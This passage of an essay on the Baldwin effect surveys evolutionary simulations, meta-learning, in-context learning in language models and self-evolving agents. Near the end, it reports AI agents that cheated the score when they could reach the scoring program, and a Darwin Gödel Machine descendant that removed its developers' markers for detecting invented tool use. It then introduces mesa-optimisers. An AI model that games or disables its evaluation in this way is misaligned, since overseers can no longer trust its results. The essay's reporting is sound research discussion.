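Turney connects this order to how learning programs choose between conclusions. Any finite set of examples is consistent with many conclusions, so something other than the examples must determine which one a program draws. Machine learning researchers call this the program's bias. A program with a strong bias considers few possibilities. It learns quickly and bad data do not easily mislead it, but it can never reach the right conclusion if that is not one of the possibilities it considers. A program with a weak bias considers many possibilities and needs more data. Turney argues that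 a strong bias is like instinct and a weak one is like learning.

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, an agent's fixed genes correspond almost exactly to a learner's bias. With 15 genes fixed, the agent has 32 possibilities to try, and with five fixed it has 32,768. If any fixed gene is wrong, the answer is not among those possibilities, so the agent can't find it by guessing.

The best number of genes for an agent to leave to learning depends on how likely its fixed genes are to be right. If each fixed gene has the same chance of being right, independently of the others, the formula gives that number.

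| Chance that a fixed gene is right | Best number of learnable genes | Average fitness with that number |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 1.01 |
| 75% | 8 | 1.45 |
| 95% | 6 | 9.7 |
| 99% | 4 | 16.9 |
| 99.9% | 0 | 19.6 |

When inborn settings are no better than coin flips, fixing any of them gains nothing. As they become more reliable, an agent does better to fix more of them, but even at 99% reliability it should keep four switches free in case it is born with a mistake. Pure instinct is best only when inborn settings are almost perfect. Selection makes the settings more reliable by removing agents with wrong genes, so the best amount of learning falls as a population evolves, even though the world has not changed.

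Turney concludes from this that programs that adjust their own bias should start with a weak bias and strengthen it gradually. In his experiments, which used a variation on Hinton and Nowlan's model, this approach did better than some of the alternatives. He conjectures that the same advice holds for any search on two levels at once, with or without evolution, but he did not test this. The advice also depends on the problem staying the same while the bias gets stronger, because a program with a strong bias would do poorly if the problem then changed.

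### Goals that evolve

Hinton and Nowlan's agents know the right answer when they find it, but an animal at best has feelings of pleasure or pain that happen to go with things that are good or bad for it. Ackley and Littman (1992) let those feelings evolve as well in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*.

Their agents live on a grid with plants to eat, predators to avoid, and trees and walls. Each agent inherits two neural networks. One rates the agent's current situation, and its weights stay fixed for life. The other chooses the agent's moves, and its weights change in response to those ratings. When a move raises the rating, the agent becomes more likely to make that move in similar circumstances, and when a move lowers it, less likely. Le's much later self-taught networks also learned from an inherited network, but that network supplied the correct move instead of a rating.

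Ackley and Littman set no fitness score. Agents reproduce if they gather enough energy and die if they starve or get eaten, so a whole population can die out. Offspring inherit the weights their parents were born with, with some changes. Ackley and Littman therefore measured success by how long a population lasted. Populations that could both evolve and learn lasted longest, followed by those that could only learn, with those that could only evolve well behind.

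Evolution alone did badly because births and deaths give selection very little information per life, while a learning agent gets a rating after every move. A population close to extinction may not have enough generations left for selection to improve it. But the ratings are only as good as the goals that produce them, and those goals improve only through selection.

The order in which genes became stable in one long-lived population matches the Baldwin effect. At first, selection mainly preserved the genes that made agents rate being near plants as good. An agent with this goal could learn to walk towards food, whatever its inborn tendencies. Later, the genes for the moves themselves became more stable than those for the goal, so agents approached plants from birth and had less need to learn to do so. Hinton and Nowlan had similarly speculated that some traits now fixed in the genes may once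 have been goals that an animal's ancestors had to work towards. Nobody had written the goal into this population by hand, though a single population is weak evidence for a general rule.

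## Does learning speed up evolution, and do learned skills become inborn?

In Ackley and Littman's long-lived population, learning kept the agents alive, and some learned behaviours later became inborn. These two effects need separate evidence, because learning can help a population find a behaviour that never becomes inborn, and an inborn behaviour may have evolved without any ancestor learning it.

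### Was the problem impossible without learning?

The best-known evidence that learning speeds up evolution is that Hinton and Nowlan's simulated populations never found the answer without it. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, argue that the model's assumptions produced the difference between populations with and without learning.

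In one experiment, 1,000 agents started with only right and wrong genes, half of each, and reproduced under the original breeding scheme. The perfect combination took over the whole population within 150 generations in 14 of 100 runs, and in 17.2% of a much larger set of runs.

Such a population has about a 0.1% chance per generation of producing a perfect agent, whose descendants then spread quickly. But random drift may first spread a wrong gene to every agent at one of the 20 positions, and without mutation a perfect agent can then never appear. A larger population tends to produce a perfect agent sooner and is less affected by drift. With about 10,000 agents, success was almost certain, even though that is only 1% of the number of possible combinations.

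Santos and colleagues also point out that a thousand learners with 1,000 guesses each can make a million attempts per generation. In a population of 100,000 agents without learning, the perfect combination took 28 generations on average to take over, about as long as Hinton and Nowlan's learners needed to solve the problem. By this count, one extra agent does as much as about ten guesses. This ratio is rough, because finding a perfect agent takes only about ten of those 28 generations, and its descendants need the rest to spread. Counting only successes in the first generation, a guess is about half as effective as an extra agent.

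The number of guesses also suited the problem unusually well. A typical agent in the original simulation had ten learnable genes, so it had 1,000 guesses to search 1,024 settings. With 30 genes in total and the same 1,000 guesses, a typical agent would face 32,768 settings, and even an unlimited population would need more than 1,000 generations to find the answer. When Santos and colleagues shrank the problem to 16 genes, with 250 guesses and 2,500 agents, they saw little reason to say that the learners were much faster.

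### One simulation, two controls

Fontanari and Santos, two of the same three researchers, later measured the benefit of learning and found it was enormous. They kept Hinton and Nowlan's settings and ran each simulation until every agent was born with the answer or until that had become impossible. For comparison, they also ran simulations without guesses, which makes a learnable gene as useless as a wrong one.

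| Starting genes | Guesses | Runs in which all agents ended up born with the answer | Average time in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ right, ¼ wrong, ½ learnable | 1,000 | 16.7% | 2,026 generations |
| ¼ right, the rest useless | None | About 1 in 10 million | Not given |
| ½ right, ½ wrong | None | 17.2% | 174 generations |

The last row is the control from the 2014 paper. Learning improves the odds about a millionfold compared with a population that starts with a quarter of its genes right. It does not improve them compared with a population that starts with half of its genes right, and the inborn answer takes more than ten times as long to take over.

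Both controls are legitimate, but they test different things. The 2014 control shows that a problem with 20 two-way switches does not require learning. The later one shows what learning adds when right genes are scarce, which seems the more realistic starting point for a new and complicated behaviour. Learning helps more as right genes become scarcer. Fontanari and Santos estimate that if only a tenth of genes were right at the start, the improvement would be 24 orders of magnitude. That figure and the one in ten million are extrapolations, because they fitted their formula to simulations in which more than 34% of genes started out right. But learning lowers the odds when few genes are learnable and nearly all are either right or wrong.

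"Speed" also has two meanings in this dispute. Populations of learners perform the behaviour almost at once, but it takes about 2,000 generations to become inborn, if it ever does.

Neither paper claims that such problems occur in nature. Fontanari and Santos think structures that are useless until complete are unlikely to exist. If they are right, the millionfold improvement applies to a kind of fitness landscape that evolving populations seldom encounter.

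### When learning slows evolution

Where fitness rises gradually, learning can slow evolution. Selection acts on what animals do, so if an animal with worse genes can learn to do nearly as well as one with better genes, the two leave nearly the same number of offspring and the better genes spread slowly. Biologists call this the hiding effect. Ancel, who called the claimed speed-up the "Baldwin expediting effect", is among those who have suggested that flexible behaviour can cause this slowing.

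Paenke, Sendhoff and Kawecki (2007), in *Influence of plasticity and learning on evolution under directional selection*, give a condition for whether plasticity speeds up or slows down evolution, based on a graph of the logarithm of fitness against the inherited value of a trait. If a little more plasticity makes the line steeper in the direction in which selection already pushes, the population evolves faster, and if it makes the line flatter, more slowly.

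Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff (2009), in *The Influence of Learning on Evolution*, put the condition in a simpler form for comparing learners with non-learners. For each inherited value x, divide fitness with learning by fitness without it:

g(x) = fitness with learning / fitness without learning

Learning speeds up evolution if g rises towards the better genes and slows it down if g falls. The proof holds for any finite population in which animals reproduce in proportion to their fitness, as long as fitness and g each only rise or only fall across the genes present.

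They illustrate a falling g with Papaj's model of insects adapting to a new host plant. An insect is born with a response x between 0 and 1, where 1 is perfect. Each of 100 learning trials closes about 6% of the remaining gap. Fitness is 1 − (1 − z)², where z is the insect's average response over its life. Suppose half the insects are born with a response of 0.2 and the other half with 0.8.

| Inherited response | Fitness without learning | Fitness with learning | g |
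|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.982 | 2.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.999 | 1.04 |

After one round of selection, the average inherited response rises from 0.5 to 0.636 without learning, but only to 0.503 with it. Learning makes this genetic change about 50 times smaller because it benefits every insect.

Learning can slow evolution even if it raises every animal's fitness by the same amount. If two animals have fitness 1 and 2, the better one leaves twice as many offspring. If learning adds 1 to both, the better one leaves only one and a half times as many.

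In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, g rises over most of the range as the number of learnable genes falls. Without learning, an agent with even one learnable switch in the wrong position has a fitness of 1, so for such agents g equals the average fitness with learning, which rises from 2.1 with 13 learnable genes to 19.96 with one.

Paenke and colleagues apply their condition to the rising part and correctly predict that learning speeds up evolution there. At the last step, g falls to 1, because an agent born with the answer scores 20 with or without learning. Without learning, getting the final gene right would multiply fitness by 20, but an agent that can guess gains only 0.2% from it. In this simulation, learning brings the population close to the inborn answer, then removes most of the selection pressure to make it fully inborn.

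The condition does not apply when a population has to cross a valley between two peaks. For that case, Paenke and colleagues cite a model by Borenstein and colleagues in which learning speeds up the crossing by making the valley shallower. In that model, the whole population moves as a single point and has to go down into the valley. In van Nimwegen and Crutchfield's model, a few mutants cross while everyone else stays on the peak, and the valley's depth hardly matters. How much learning helps with deceptive tasks such as the T-maze may therefore depend on which model describes them better.

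### Why some genes stay learnable

Harvey's 1993 paper attributes the learnable genes that persisted in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation to genetic drift, since selection on the last few is so weak that chance has a large effect. Suppose only one position is still undecided, and half of the 1,000 agents have the right gene there while the other half have the learnable one. The right gene has a fitness advantage of 0.2%, but by the standard formula for weak selection, the learnable gene still takes over the population about 13% of the time.

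The answer becomes fully inborn only if the right gene wins at all 20 positions, so a learnable gene can prevent this by taking over any one of them. In one of Fontanari and Santos's runs, this had happened by generation 91. Their overall success rate of 16.7% is what we would expect if the right gene won about 91% of the time at each position independently. Selection may therefore establish the right gene at nearly every position and still leave one or two connections to be learned.

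Making learning easier beyond a certain point reduces the chance that the answer becomes inborn. Fontanari and Santos found that the best number of guesses for 20 genes is about 256, well below the original 1,000. With very few guesses, hardly any agent finds the answer, and with very many, being born with it gives little advantage. When they let each agent inherit its own limit of up to 2,000 guesses, selection favoured high limits instead of the best number, partly because the fitness formula rewards the share of guesses left unused. An agent that succeeds after 200 guesses scores 4.8 if its limit is 250 and 16.2 if its limit is 1,000. An animal with a larger capacity for trial and error would probably be worse off in some other way.

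In this model, every gene is equally hard to replace by learning, but some parts of a real skill are harder to learn than others. Suppose one part of a skill takes 200 tries to learn and another takes two. Under the same fitness formula, an animal born with the hard part gains about 24% in fitness, while one born with the easy part gains 0.2%. We would expect the hard part to become inborn and the easy part to stay learned. *What the Baldwin Effect affects depends on the nature of plasticity* (2020) studies this question, separating how hard each element of a trait is to acquire from how much it matters to fitness.

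There is little evidence from wild animals. Santos and colleagues discuss dark-eyed juncos, songbirds that established a new population in coastal California. Yeh and Price proposed that a flexible breeding season helped the birds settle there, and presented this as the first quantitative evidence for Baldwin's idea. But they did not show that the new breeding season had become inborn, so the case supports only the claim that flexibility helps a population get established.

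### Programs that leave the work to a learner

Computer experiments can measure inborn and learned ability separately in every generation. Le (2026), in *Relocating Nonlinearity*, does this with genetic programming, which evolves small programs (here, short formulas). Le passes each program's output, which would normally be the answer, to a standard learning method, fits that method from scratch for every program, and scores the combined result. Offspring inherit the program but nothing the learning method found, as in the Baldwin effect.

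One task is parity with four inputs, each +1 or −1, where the answer is the product of all four. A program can compute the product directly, or it can add up the inputs and leave the learner to discover which answer goes with each sum. The possible sums are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and the right answers for them are +1, −1, +1, −1 and +1. The sum is a poor answer on its own, but the learner can use it to get every case right.

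Le ran nine tasks with six learners and with no learner, using 30 runs of 100 programs over 100 generations for each combination. Learning clearly helped evolution solve the tasks. Two of 30 runs solved four-input parity without a learner, while all 30 did with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. On six-input parity, no run succeeded without a learner, but 19 to 26 of the 30 runs did with each of the three tree-based learners.

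The skill rarely became inborn, however. Inborn ability caught up with learned ability in only one of the 54 combinations that included learning, and in 44 of them the gap widened over the generations. On four-input parity with a random forest, the best program's own accuracy fell from 0.713 to 0.394, which is worse than guessing, while its accuracy after learning rose from 0.713 to 1.

These numbers probably understate how much became inborn, because the test counts only correct answers before learning. A simple linear learner can multiply a program's output by −1, so a program that always gives the opposite of the right answer does perfectly after learning. Its inborn accuracy is zero, even though it contains the whole solution except for the sign. In Le's measurements, the parity programs from successful runs with linear learners were as complex as the task required. The finding that little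 became inborn still holds for tree-based learners, because their programs were simpler and the learners supplied the rest of the solution.

Learning also didn't reduce any program's fitness in Le's experiment. As Le reports, Mayley argued in 1996 that learning both smooths the fitness landscape and shields genes from selection, and that a skill becomes inborn only when the drawbacks of learning outweigh the shielding. By that argument, skills should stay learned when learning doesn't reduce fitness, and in this experiment they did. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, by contrast, each guess reduced an agent's fitness, so selection favoured agents that needed fewer guesses.

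### Networks that are born ready to learn

In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) evolved the starting weights of neural networks. In every generation, each network trained briefly by gradient descent and was then scored. Offspring inherited their parents' pre-training weights, with small random changes.

In the main task, a network learned which attributes belong to which items, for example that a canary can fly. Each network trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) per generation, and evolution ran for 4,000 generations. A network with no evolutionary history needed 1,597 epochs on average to reach more than 99% accuracy, and the final evolved network needed 148. But evolution did not reduce the networks' error before training, which stayed flat or rose throughout.

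Midler and Pan Vazquez count the faster training as support for the Baldwin effect. It supports the claim that selection can produce better learners. The population had gradient descent from the start, so selection was optimising an existing ability to learn. Only a readiness to learn became inborn. The experiment also does not show that learning sped up evolution, since networks that evolved on the same task without any training during life also reached the accuracy target within 4,000 generations.

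The contrast is clearer in a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Evolution alone and gradient descent alone both produced networks that kept the pole up for all 1,000 time steps. After 2,000 generations of evolution combined with training, the evolved networks, tested at birth, kept it up for about five steps, no better than untrained ones.

The size of the speed-up is also less certain than the statistics suggest. The 148-epoch figure has a standard deviation of zero, probably because the repeated tests all started from one evolved network. Repeating the whole evolutionary run would show how much the figure varies.

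### Chess players and competing cells

*Personality Requires Struggle* (Resendez Prado, 2026) tested whether the Baldwin effect occurs in chess, both by learning speeding up evolution and by learned skills becoming inborn. A fixed program suggested moves, and eight small evolved networks adjusted its preferences. In half of the main runs, a Hebbian-type rule also changed the networks' weights during each game, but offspring did not inherit these changes. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 50 generations, with ten runs per condition.

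Learning did not raise the final level. The average best fitness was 0.471 with learning and 0.485 without it, a difference well within chance. The runs differed in how they got there, and Resendez Prado distinguishes three regimes:

- In the "exploration" regime, agents that learned played against a different chess program. Their fitness rose slowly and was still rising at the end, and the runs drifted apart in style.
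- In the "lottery" regime, agents without learning improved through a few lucky mutations and then stalled. One run kept the same best agent from generation 3 onwards.
- In the "transparent" regime, the opponent was the same kind of program as the one suggesting the moves. In three of four such pairings, the evolved networks soon stopped interfering and accepted every suggestion. In the fourth, the best score never changed after the first generation.

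These regimes describe how learning affects the search, and 50 generations are too few to tell whether the learners would eventually have pulled ahead. To test for inborn skill, Resendez Prado switched off learning in two evolved agents. One still agreed with its opponent's expected moves on 44% of turns, against 22.5% for the suggesting program alone, which Resendez Prado reads as partial assimilation. But the runs without learning averaged 41.8%, so evolution can produce about this much agreement without learning. The other agent won more games with its learning switched off. Resendez Prado does not claim to have fully demonstrated the Baldwin effect, which would require tracking how skills become inborn over hundreds of generations.

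*Neuroevolution Arena* (Ge and Cheng, 2026) simulates up to 10,000 cells that compete for space on a grid, each with its own two-part neural network. The experiment compares three schemes. In one, both parts evolve; in another, both learn from reward during life; and in the last, the first part evolves while the second learns. Each combination of scheme and network size has three runs of 50,000 generations.

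Among the smaller networks, cells that learned had about twice the recorded fitness of cells that only evolved. They also lived more than twice as long. But when Ge and Cheng froze all the networks and had them compete in pairs, the smaller networks that had only evolved did best, winning 11 of 15 comparisons. The ranking of the schemes changed with network size, and it is not stable with three runs each.

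Ge and Cheng decline to call any of this a Baldwin effect. In the mixed scheme, offspring inherit averages of weights that their parents changed by learning, which is closer to Lamarckian inheritance than to the Baldwin effect. The frozen contests also leave out learning, so they cannot show whether learning helps cells cope with a new opponent. They say a proper test would have to vary the learning schedule, or let it evolve, and measure the cells while they can still learn.

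## What do these experiments show about learned adaptation in artificial agents?

Most of the agents described so far learned things their ancestors had already been tested on during evolution. An agent in practical use will meet situations that nobody tried while building it, so the value of evolved learning depends on how well it works in those situations.

### Learning what no ancestor had to learn

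Success in the T-maze doesn't show that agents can learn in general, because their ancestors met the large reward in both arms. Evolution may have built only a switch between two ready-made behaviours, as Tonelli and Mouret (2011) point out in *On the Relationships between Synaptic Plasticity and Generative Systems*. Their stricter test of general learning ability is whether a network can learn every possible pairing of stimuli with actions when only the rewards change and the wiring and plasticity rule stay the same.

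The number of pairings grows exponentially, so testing them all during evolution soon becomes impractical. Tonelli and Mouret therefore looked for networks that are guaranteed to learn every set of pairings if they can learn a few. They concluded that testing a few sets is enough if the genotype describes the network compactly, with rules that apply to many neurons at once. By their count, Chalmers had needed at least ten of 30 possible tasks.

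Their follow-up, *On the Relationships between Generative Encodings, Regularity, and Learning Abilities* (Tonelli and Mouret, 2013), measured this in a simulated Skinner box, a cage where an animal learns which lever to press for each light. There were four lights and four levers, and several lights could share a lever, so there were 4^4 = 256 possible sets of pairings. Evolution used between one and seven of these sets, picked at random. For each set, a network started with random plastic weights and had 90 trials, with a reward or punishment after each. At the end of each run, Tonelli and Mouret tested the best network on all 256 sets.

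In 630 runs, Tonelli and Mouret compared a direct encoding, in which each connection has its own genes, with two compact encodings. The more compact of the two describes whole groups of identical neurons. With the direct encoding, evolution needed at least six sets of associations to produce networks that learned as generally as those the most compact encoding produced with two.

Symmetry explains how so few tests can be enough. Suppose a network treats all four lights alike and all four levers alike. If it can learn to press lever B for every light, it can also learn to press lever C for every light, because nothing in its wiring distinguishes the levers. Only the way the lights share levers matters, and there are five patterns: all four lights on one lever, three and one, two and two, two and one and one, or four different levers. Testing one set of each pattern would therefore cover all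 256 sets.

The evolved networks were not perfectly symmetrical, but the more regular ones tended to learn more generally, whatever the encoding. But one network with very little symmetry scored 0.99 out of 1 on the full test, and a much more regular one, evolved on a single set, scored only 0.70.

Some of this generality came from the designers. The compact encodings grouped neurons in fours, which matched the four lights and four levers. The reward followed each action immediately, so the networks never had to work out which earlier action had earned it. Tonelli and Mouret add that general learning depends on connections that bring no short-term advantage. If connections reduced fitness and the environment stayed constant, selection would remove them.

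### Gradient descent in place of selection

Most recent work on meta-learning (training a system so that it becomes able to learn new tasks) uses gradient descent for the slow search that evolution carried out in the earlier experiments. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on many slot-machine problems. Each problem lasted 100 plays and had two machines that paid 1 or 0, whose chances of paying 1 were drawn at random. The network received its last choice, the reward and the play number. They reset its activity before each problem. After 20,000 problems, they froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new problems.

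They measured regret, the expected reward lost by not always playing the better machine. A player that chooses at random earns 50 points on average, and always playing the better machine would earn 66.7, so the average regret without learning is 16.7. With frozen weights, the network had less regret than two standard hand-designed methods, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than Gittins indices, which are optimal for this problem. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input, performance fell to chance. As in the fixed-weight robots that Stanley and colleagues evolved, the learning took place in the network's recurrent activity. (The published curves average the best five of 100 training settings, so a typical run was probably worse.)

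Gradient descent can make use of a learning mechanism too weak for selection to notice. Suppose one machine pays 75% of the time and the other 25%. An agent repeats its choice after a win with probability 0.5 + ε and switches after a loss with the same probability. Its average reward per play works out at

0.5 + 0.25ε

With ε at 0.02, the agent gains half a point over 100 plays, while luck typically moves its total by about five points either way. Selection on one life per agent would hardly distinguish it from an agent that ignores reward. Gradient training averages over many lives and adjusts all the weights in the direction that raises the average, so it can strengthen the learning mechanism from the start. This works because the agent's choices are partly random, so a small change in the weights changes the average reward. If the agent always turned left when its output was below a fixed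 threshold, a small shift in that output would usually change neither its choice nor its reward.

In *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and Chen, 2016), a recurrent network keeps its activity over several attempts at the same task, and training maximises the total reward across them. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this teaches exploration without explicit instruction because what the agent finds out on its first attempt raises its reward on later ones. On new small problems, the trained network performed nearly as well as hand-designed algorithms with proven guarantees, and the method also worked on navigation from images.

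### Evolving a good place to start

Another approach keeps gradient descent as the learning method within a life and searches for starting weights that make it fast. The best-known version is MAML, which also uses gradient descent for the outer search. For a network with starting weights θ, one learning step on a task gives

θ′ = θ − α·∇L(θ)

Here L is the error on the task, ∇L is its gradient and α is the learning rate. MAML adjusts θ to reduce the error after this step, averaged over many tasks. This requires computing how θ′ depends on θ, which takes a lot of computation when learning has many steps.

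Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect*, replaced the outer search with evolution. Each network learned by gradient descent and was then scored, and its offspring inherited mutated copies of its starting weights, not its learned ones. In one task, networks had to fit a wave after seeing ten points on it, and the wave's height and position varied from life to life. Without learning, a network can do no better than output the average of all the waves. For the ranges they used, this average is a wave with a height of about 1.6, and outputting it gives a mean squared error of about 3, so a population whose error falls well below 3 must be learning.

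Fernando and colleagues found that MAML needed less data in simple cases, while evolution was more general because it could search over discrete settings, which have no gradient, and allowed any number of learning steps. They also evolved a simulated cheetah that had to run at a given speed or in a given direction. Inheriting only the starting weights worked better on one of these two task families, and inheriting the learned weights worked better on the other.

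In the experiments of Fernando and colleagues, as in the later work of Midler and Pan Vazquez, evolution improved learners that already had gradient descent, and a readiness to learn became inborn. Fernando and colleagues argue that the Baldwin effect can not only smooth a rugged fitness landscape but also prepare a population for a family of tasks that no fixed behaviour could solve.

Researchers have since searched for the learning rule as well. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes et al., 2021) evolved the formula that a reinforcement learner minimises. Starting from scratch on simple tasks, evolution rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method that corrects each prediction of future reward using the next one. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) used gradients to search for a rule while a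 population of agents learned in many environments. The resulting rule beat existing hand-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games and did well on games not used in the search. A rule discovered on a wider range of environments transferred better, much as Chalmers found with his small set of tasks. But the designers supplied deep networks, gradient-based updates and a reward signal, so this search, too, covered only agents that could already learn.

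### Language models that learn from their prompts

A language model predicts the next piece of a text. If a prompt gives a few examples of a task, the model can often do the task on a new case, although its weights stay fixed. For instance, a prompt might label an apple "dax", a hammer "wug" and a pear "dax", and then ask about a plum. The answer "dax" can't have been stored in the weights, because the labels are invented. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) called this in-context learning and described it as an inner loop within the outer loop of training.

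The parallel with the evolved agents looks like this.

| | Simulated bees | Wang and colleagues' agent | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow search | Selection among 100 bees | Gradient descent on one network | Gradient descent on one network |
| What it sets | Wiring, weights and plasticity rule | Weights | Weights |
| One "life" | 300 flights | 100 plays | One prompt and the reply |
| Feedback during life | Nectar | Reward | Examples in the text |
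| Where new knowledge is stored | Changing weights | Recurrent activity | Activity computed from the text so far |

*Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) treats evolution and learning within a lifetime as nested timescales, in which the slower process makes the faster one more efficient, and gives the Baldwin effect as an example. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the training of language models on text a "crappy evolution".

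In-context learning can also appear abruptly. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text (a token is a word or part of one) than the 50th. This gap widened sharply over a short period early in training. At the same time, the models developed induction heads, parts of the network that complete repeated patterns. If a text contains "Mrs Okafor" and later "Mrs", an induction head raises the chance of "Okafor". An induction head needs a component in an earlier layer that records, at each position, which token came before it. The induction head uses those records to find where the current token appeared earlier, and copies the token that followed.

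Neither component can do this job alone, so the mechanism resembles the bees' combination of a reward connection and controlled plasticity. Single-layer models never formed induction heads. Olsson and colleagues showed by intervention that these heads cause much of the in-context learning in small models, but their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning in an in-context classification task*, reproduced the sudden change in a minimal network and traced it to parts that have to be learned in order because each depends on the one before.

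The training data also determine whether in-context learning appears. Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained networks to label handwritten characters. The networks learned from context when there were many classes, most of them rare, when examples of a class came in clusters, and when the label of a class could change. When there were few classes and their labels were stable, the networks stored the labels in their weights. Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi make the same distinction between constant and changeable facts for evolution.

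In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós and colleagues varied how many different line-fitting problems a network was trained on. Below a certain number, the network behaved as if it were choosing among the problems it had trained on. Above it, the network solved new problems about as well as a standard statistical method. Variety had the same effect in AutoML-Zero, where programs evolved on a single task hard-coded its answers.

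In-context learning can also disappear. Singh and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, kept training networks long after the ability had appeared, on data that could be solved either by learning from the context or by recalling labels stored in the weights. The networks gradually came to rely on the stored labels. This looks like genetic assimilation, since something the networks once learned afresh in each context became fixed. Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explained both the appearance and the loss as a balance between how well a strategy predicts the data and how complex it is. They predict that the switch to stored answers takes longer when the training tasks are more varied. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small networks trained on artificial data, and it is uncertain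 how much of it holds for commercial language models.

### Where the comparison with evolution fails

A language model is trained without a population that competes and reproduces, so there is no first learner that could die out by chance or whose descendants could take over in seven generations. Training also corrects every prediction instead of scoring the model on a whole life, so using earlier text to predict later text helps at each token.

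The long waits may have a different cause too. The bees probably waited for a lucky combination of mutations, but a similar curve can come from gradual change. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak and colleagues (2022) trained networks by gradient descent on parity problems. The error stayed flat for a long time and then fell suddenly, but the networks had been making steady progress that did not show up in the error, as the gradient slowly strengthened the weights from the relevant inputs.

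Gradient descent still needs an informative gradient. On a parity problem with many relevant inputs, the gradient is extremely weak, and training time grows steeply with the number of those inputs. Selection has an advantage where the score has no useful gradient, as with the discrete settings that Fernando and colleagues evolved.

### Agents that change how they search

Some recent AI systems also keep what they have learned after a prompt ends. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) define a self-evolving agent as one that uses its own experience to change its model, context (such as prompts and memory), tools or architecture, in order to do better in future. The change has to last, so following the instructions in one prompt does not count. They describe fully autonomous self-evolution as an aspiration and include many systems that fall short of it.

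*Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEvo, a system in which a language model edits how the search is done. Ordinary search programs of this kind repeat a fixed cycle of picking a good candidate, asking a language model to improve it, and scoring the result. AEvo pauses this cycle from time to time so that the editing model can read the record of past candidates and failures. The editing model then rewrites the search procedure, or the notes and tools of the agent doing the searching, and the search resumes.

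One test was to reduce the number of cycles a program took on a simulated processor. The fixed procedures levelled off, while AEvo also hit plateaus but then improved in steps. Its best run reached 1,138 cycles within 100 rounds and 1,121 within 200. How much the editing helped depended heavily on the model.

| System | With GPT-5.4 | With Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent alone | 1,667 | 1,615 |
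| Coding agent with AEvo | 1,138 | 1,519 |
| OpenEvolve, a fixed procedure | 2,464 | 2,411 |

These results are the best of three runs, so they are weak evidence of how a typical run performs. Zhang and colleagues report averages on two standard benchmarks, where AEvo beat the best fixed procedure by 53.8 to 44.3 and by 47.0 to 36.0, at about three times the cost per round.

In one recorded search on an abstract reasoning task, the editor added sampling of several answers, repaired the code that read the feedback, and increased the number of revisions. When progress stopped, it dropped out-of-date feedback and asked for more varied candidates, which produced the best result. Its next two edits made the results worse. A population of bees on a plateau can't change its search in this way, because its mutation and selection rules are fixed. But the editor was already a capable learner with a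 great deal of knowledge when it began improving the search.

Zhang and colleagues also kept the scoring program out of the agents' reach. Without this protection, agents in two of three runs on the processor task found ways to cheat the score and produced no valid result.

The theory of such systems is very new. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, dated November 2026, compare three ways in which a population can adjust to a sudden change. Each individual chooses between two actions, and only one of them succeeds in a given generation. If action A succeeds with probability p and a lineage chooses it with probability f, the growth it loses per generation compared with the best lineage is

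R = p·log(p/f) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

The loss is zero when f = p. In the example, p jumps from 0.4 to 0.6, and one individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour. The question is how long the population takes to cut its loss to 1% of the starting value.

Adaptation takes about 145 generations with natural selection alone. The better lineage's logarithmic growth rate is 0.081 per generation higher, and it needs about 114 generations just to become half the population. When individuals also learn and pass on what they learned (the Lamarckian case), closing a tenth of the remaining gap each generation, adaptation takes 22 generations. When they also try a random variation each generation and keep any gain (the agent-directed case), it takes 6.2. Trying ten variations per generation lowers this only to 3.9, because in this example no single variation can close more than half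 of the gap.

The ranking depends on these assumptions. If inherited learning closed less than about 7.8% of the gap each generation, selection would be faster in the long run. The model also has no mutation, so selection can't find the new behaviour unless some individual already has it, and it assumes that learning is present from the start and always changes behaviour in the right direction. It leaves out the Baldwinian case, in which individuals learn but their offspring start afresh, so it can't be compared directly with most experiments on learning and evolution.

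In a further version, Lo and Zhao drop the last assumption and give the evaluator that guides learning and search the wrong target. More search then takes the agents to the wrong behaviour faster. Natural selection can correct the error because it responds to actual success, but it does so slowly if the target is nearly right. If the evaluator aims at 0.55 instead of 0.6, by their formula a lineage with the right target grows faster by only 0.005 per generation. Starting from one in 10,000, it would need roughly 1,800 generations to reach half the population. AI developers seldom have a second, independent selection process, which is why Lo and Zhao argue for evaluation that the system does not control. They cite a coding agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which one descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers that its developers used to detect invented tool use.

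### Could training produce an optimiser with a different goal?

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues ask what happens if a search produces a system that itself searches. They call a system an optimiser if it searches possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimiser in this sense, and it might produce another, which they call a mesa-optimiser.

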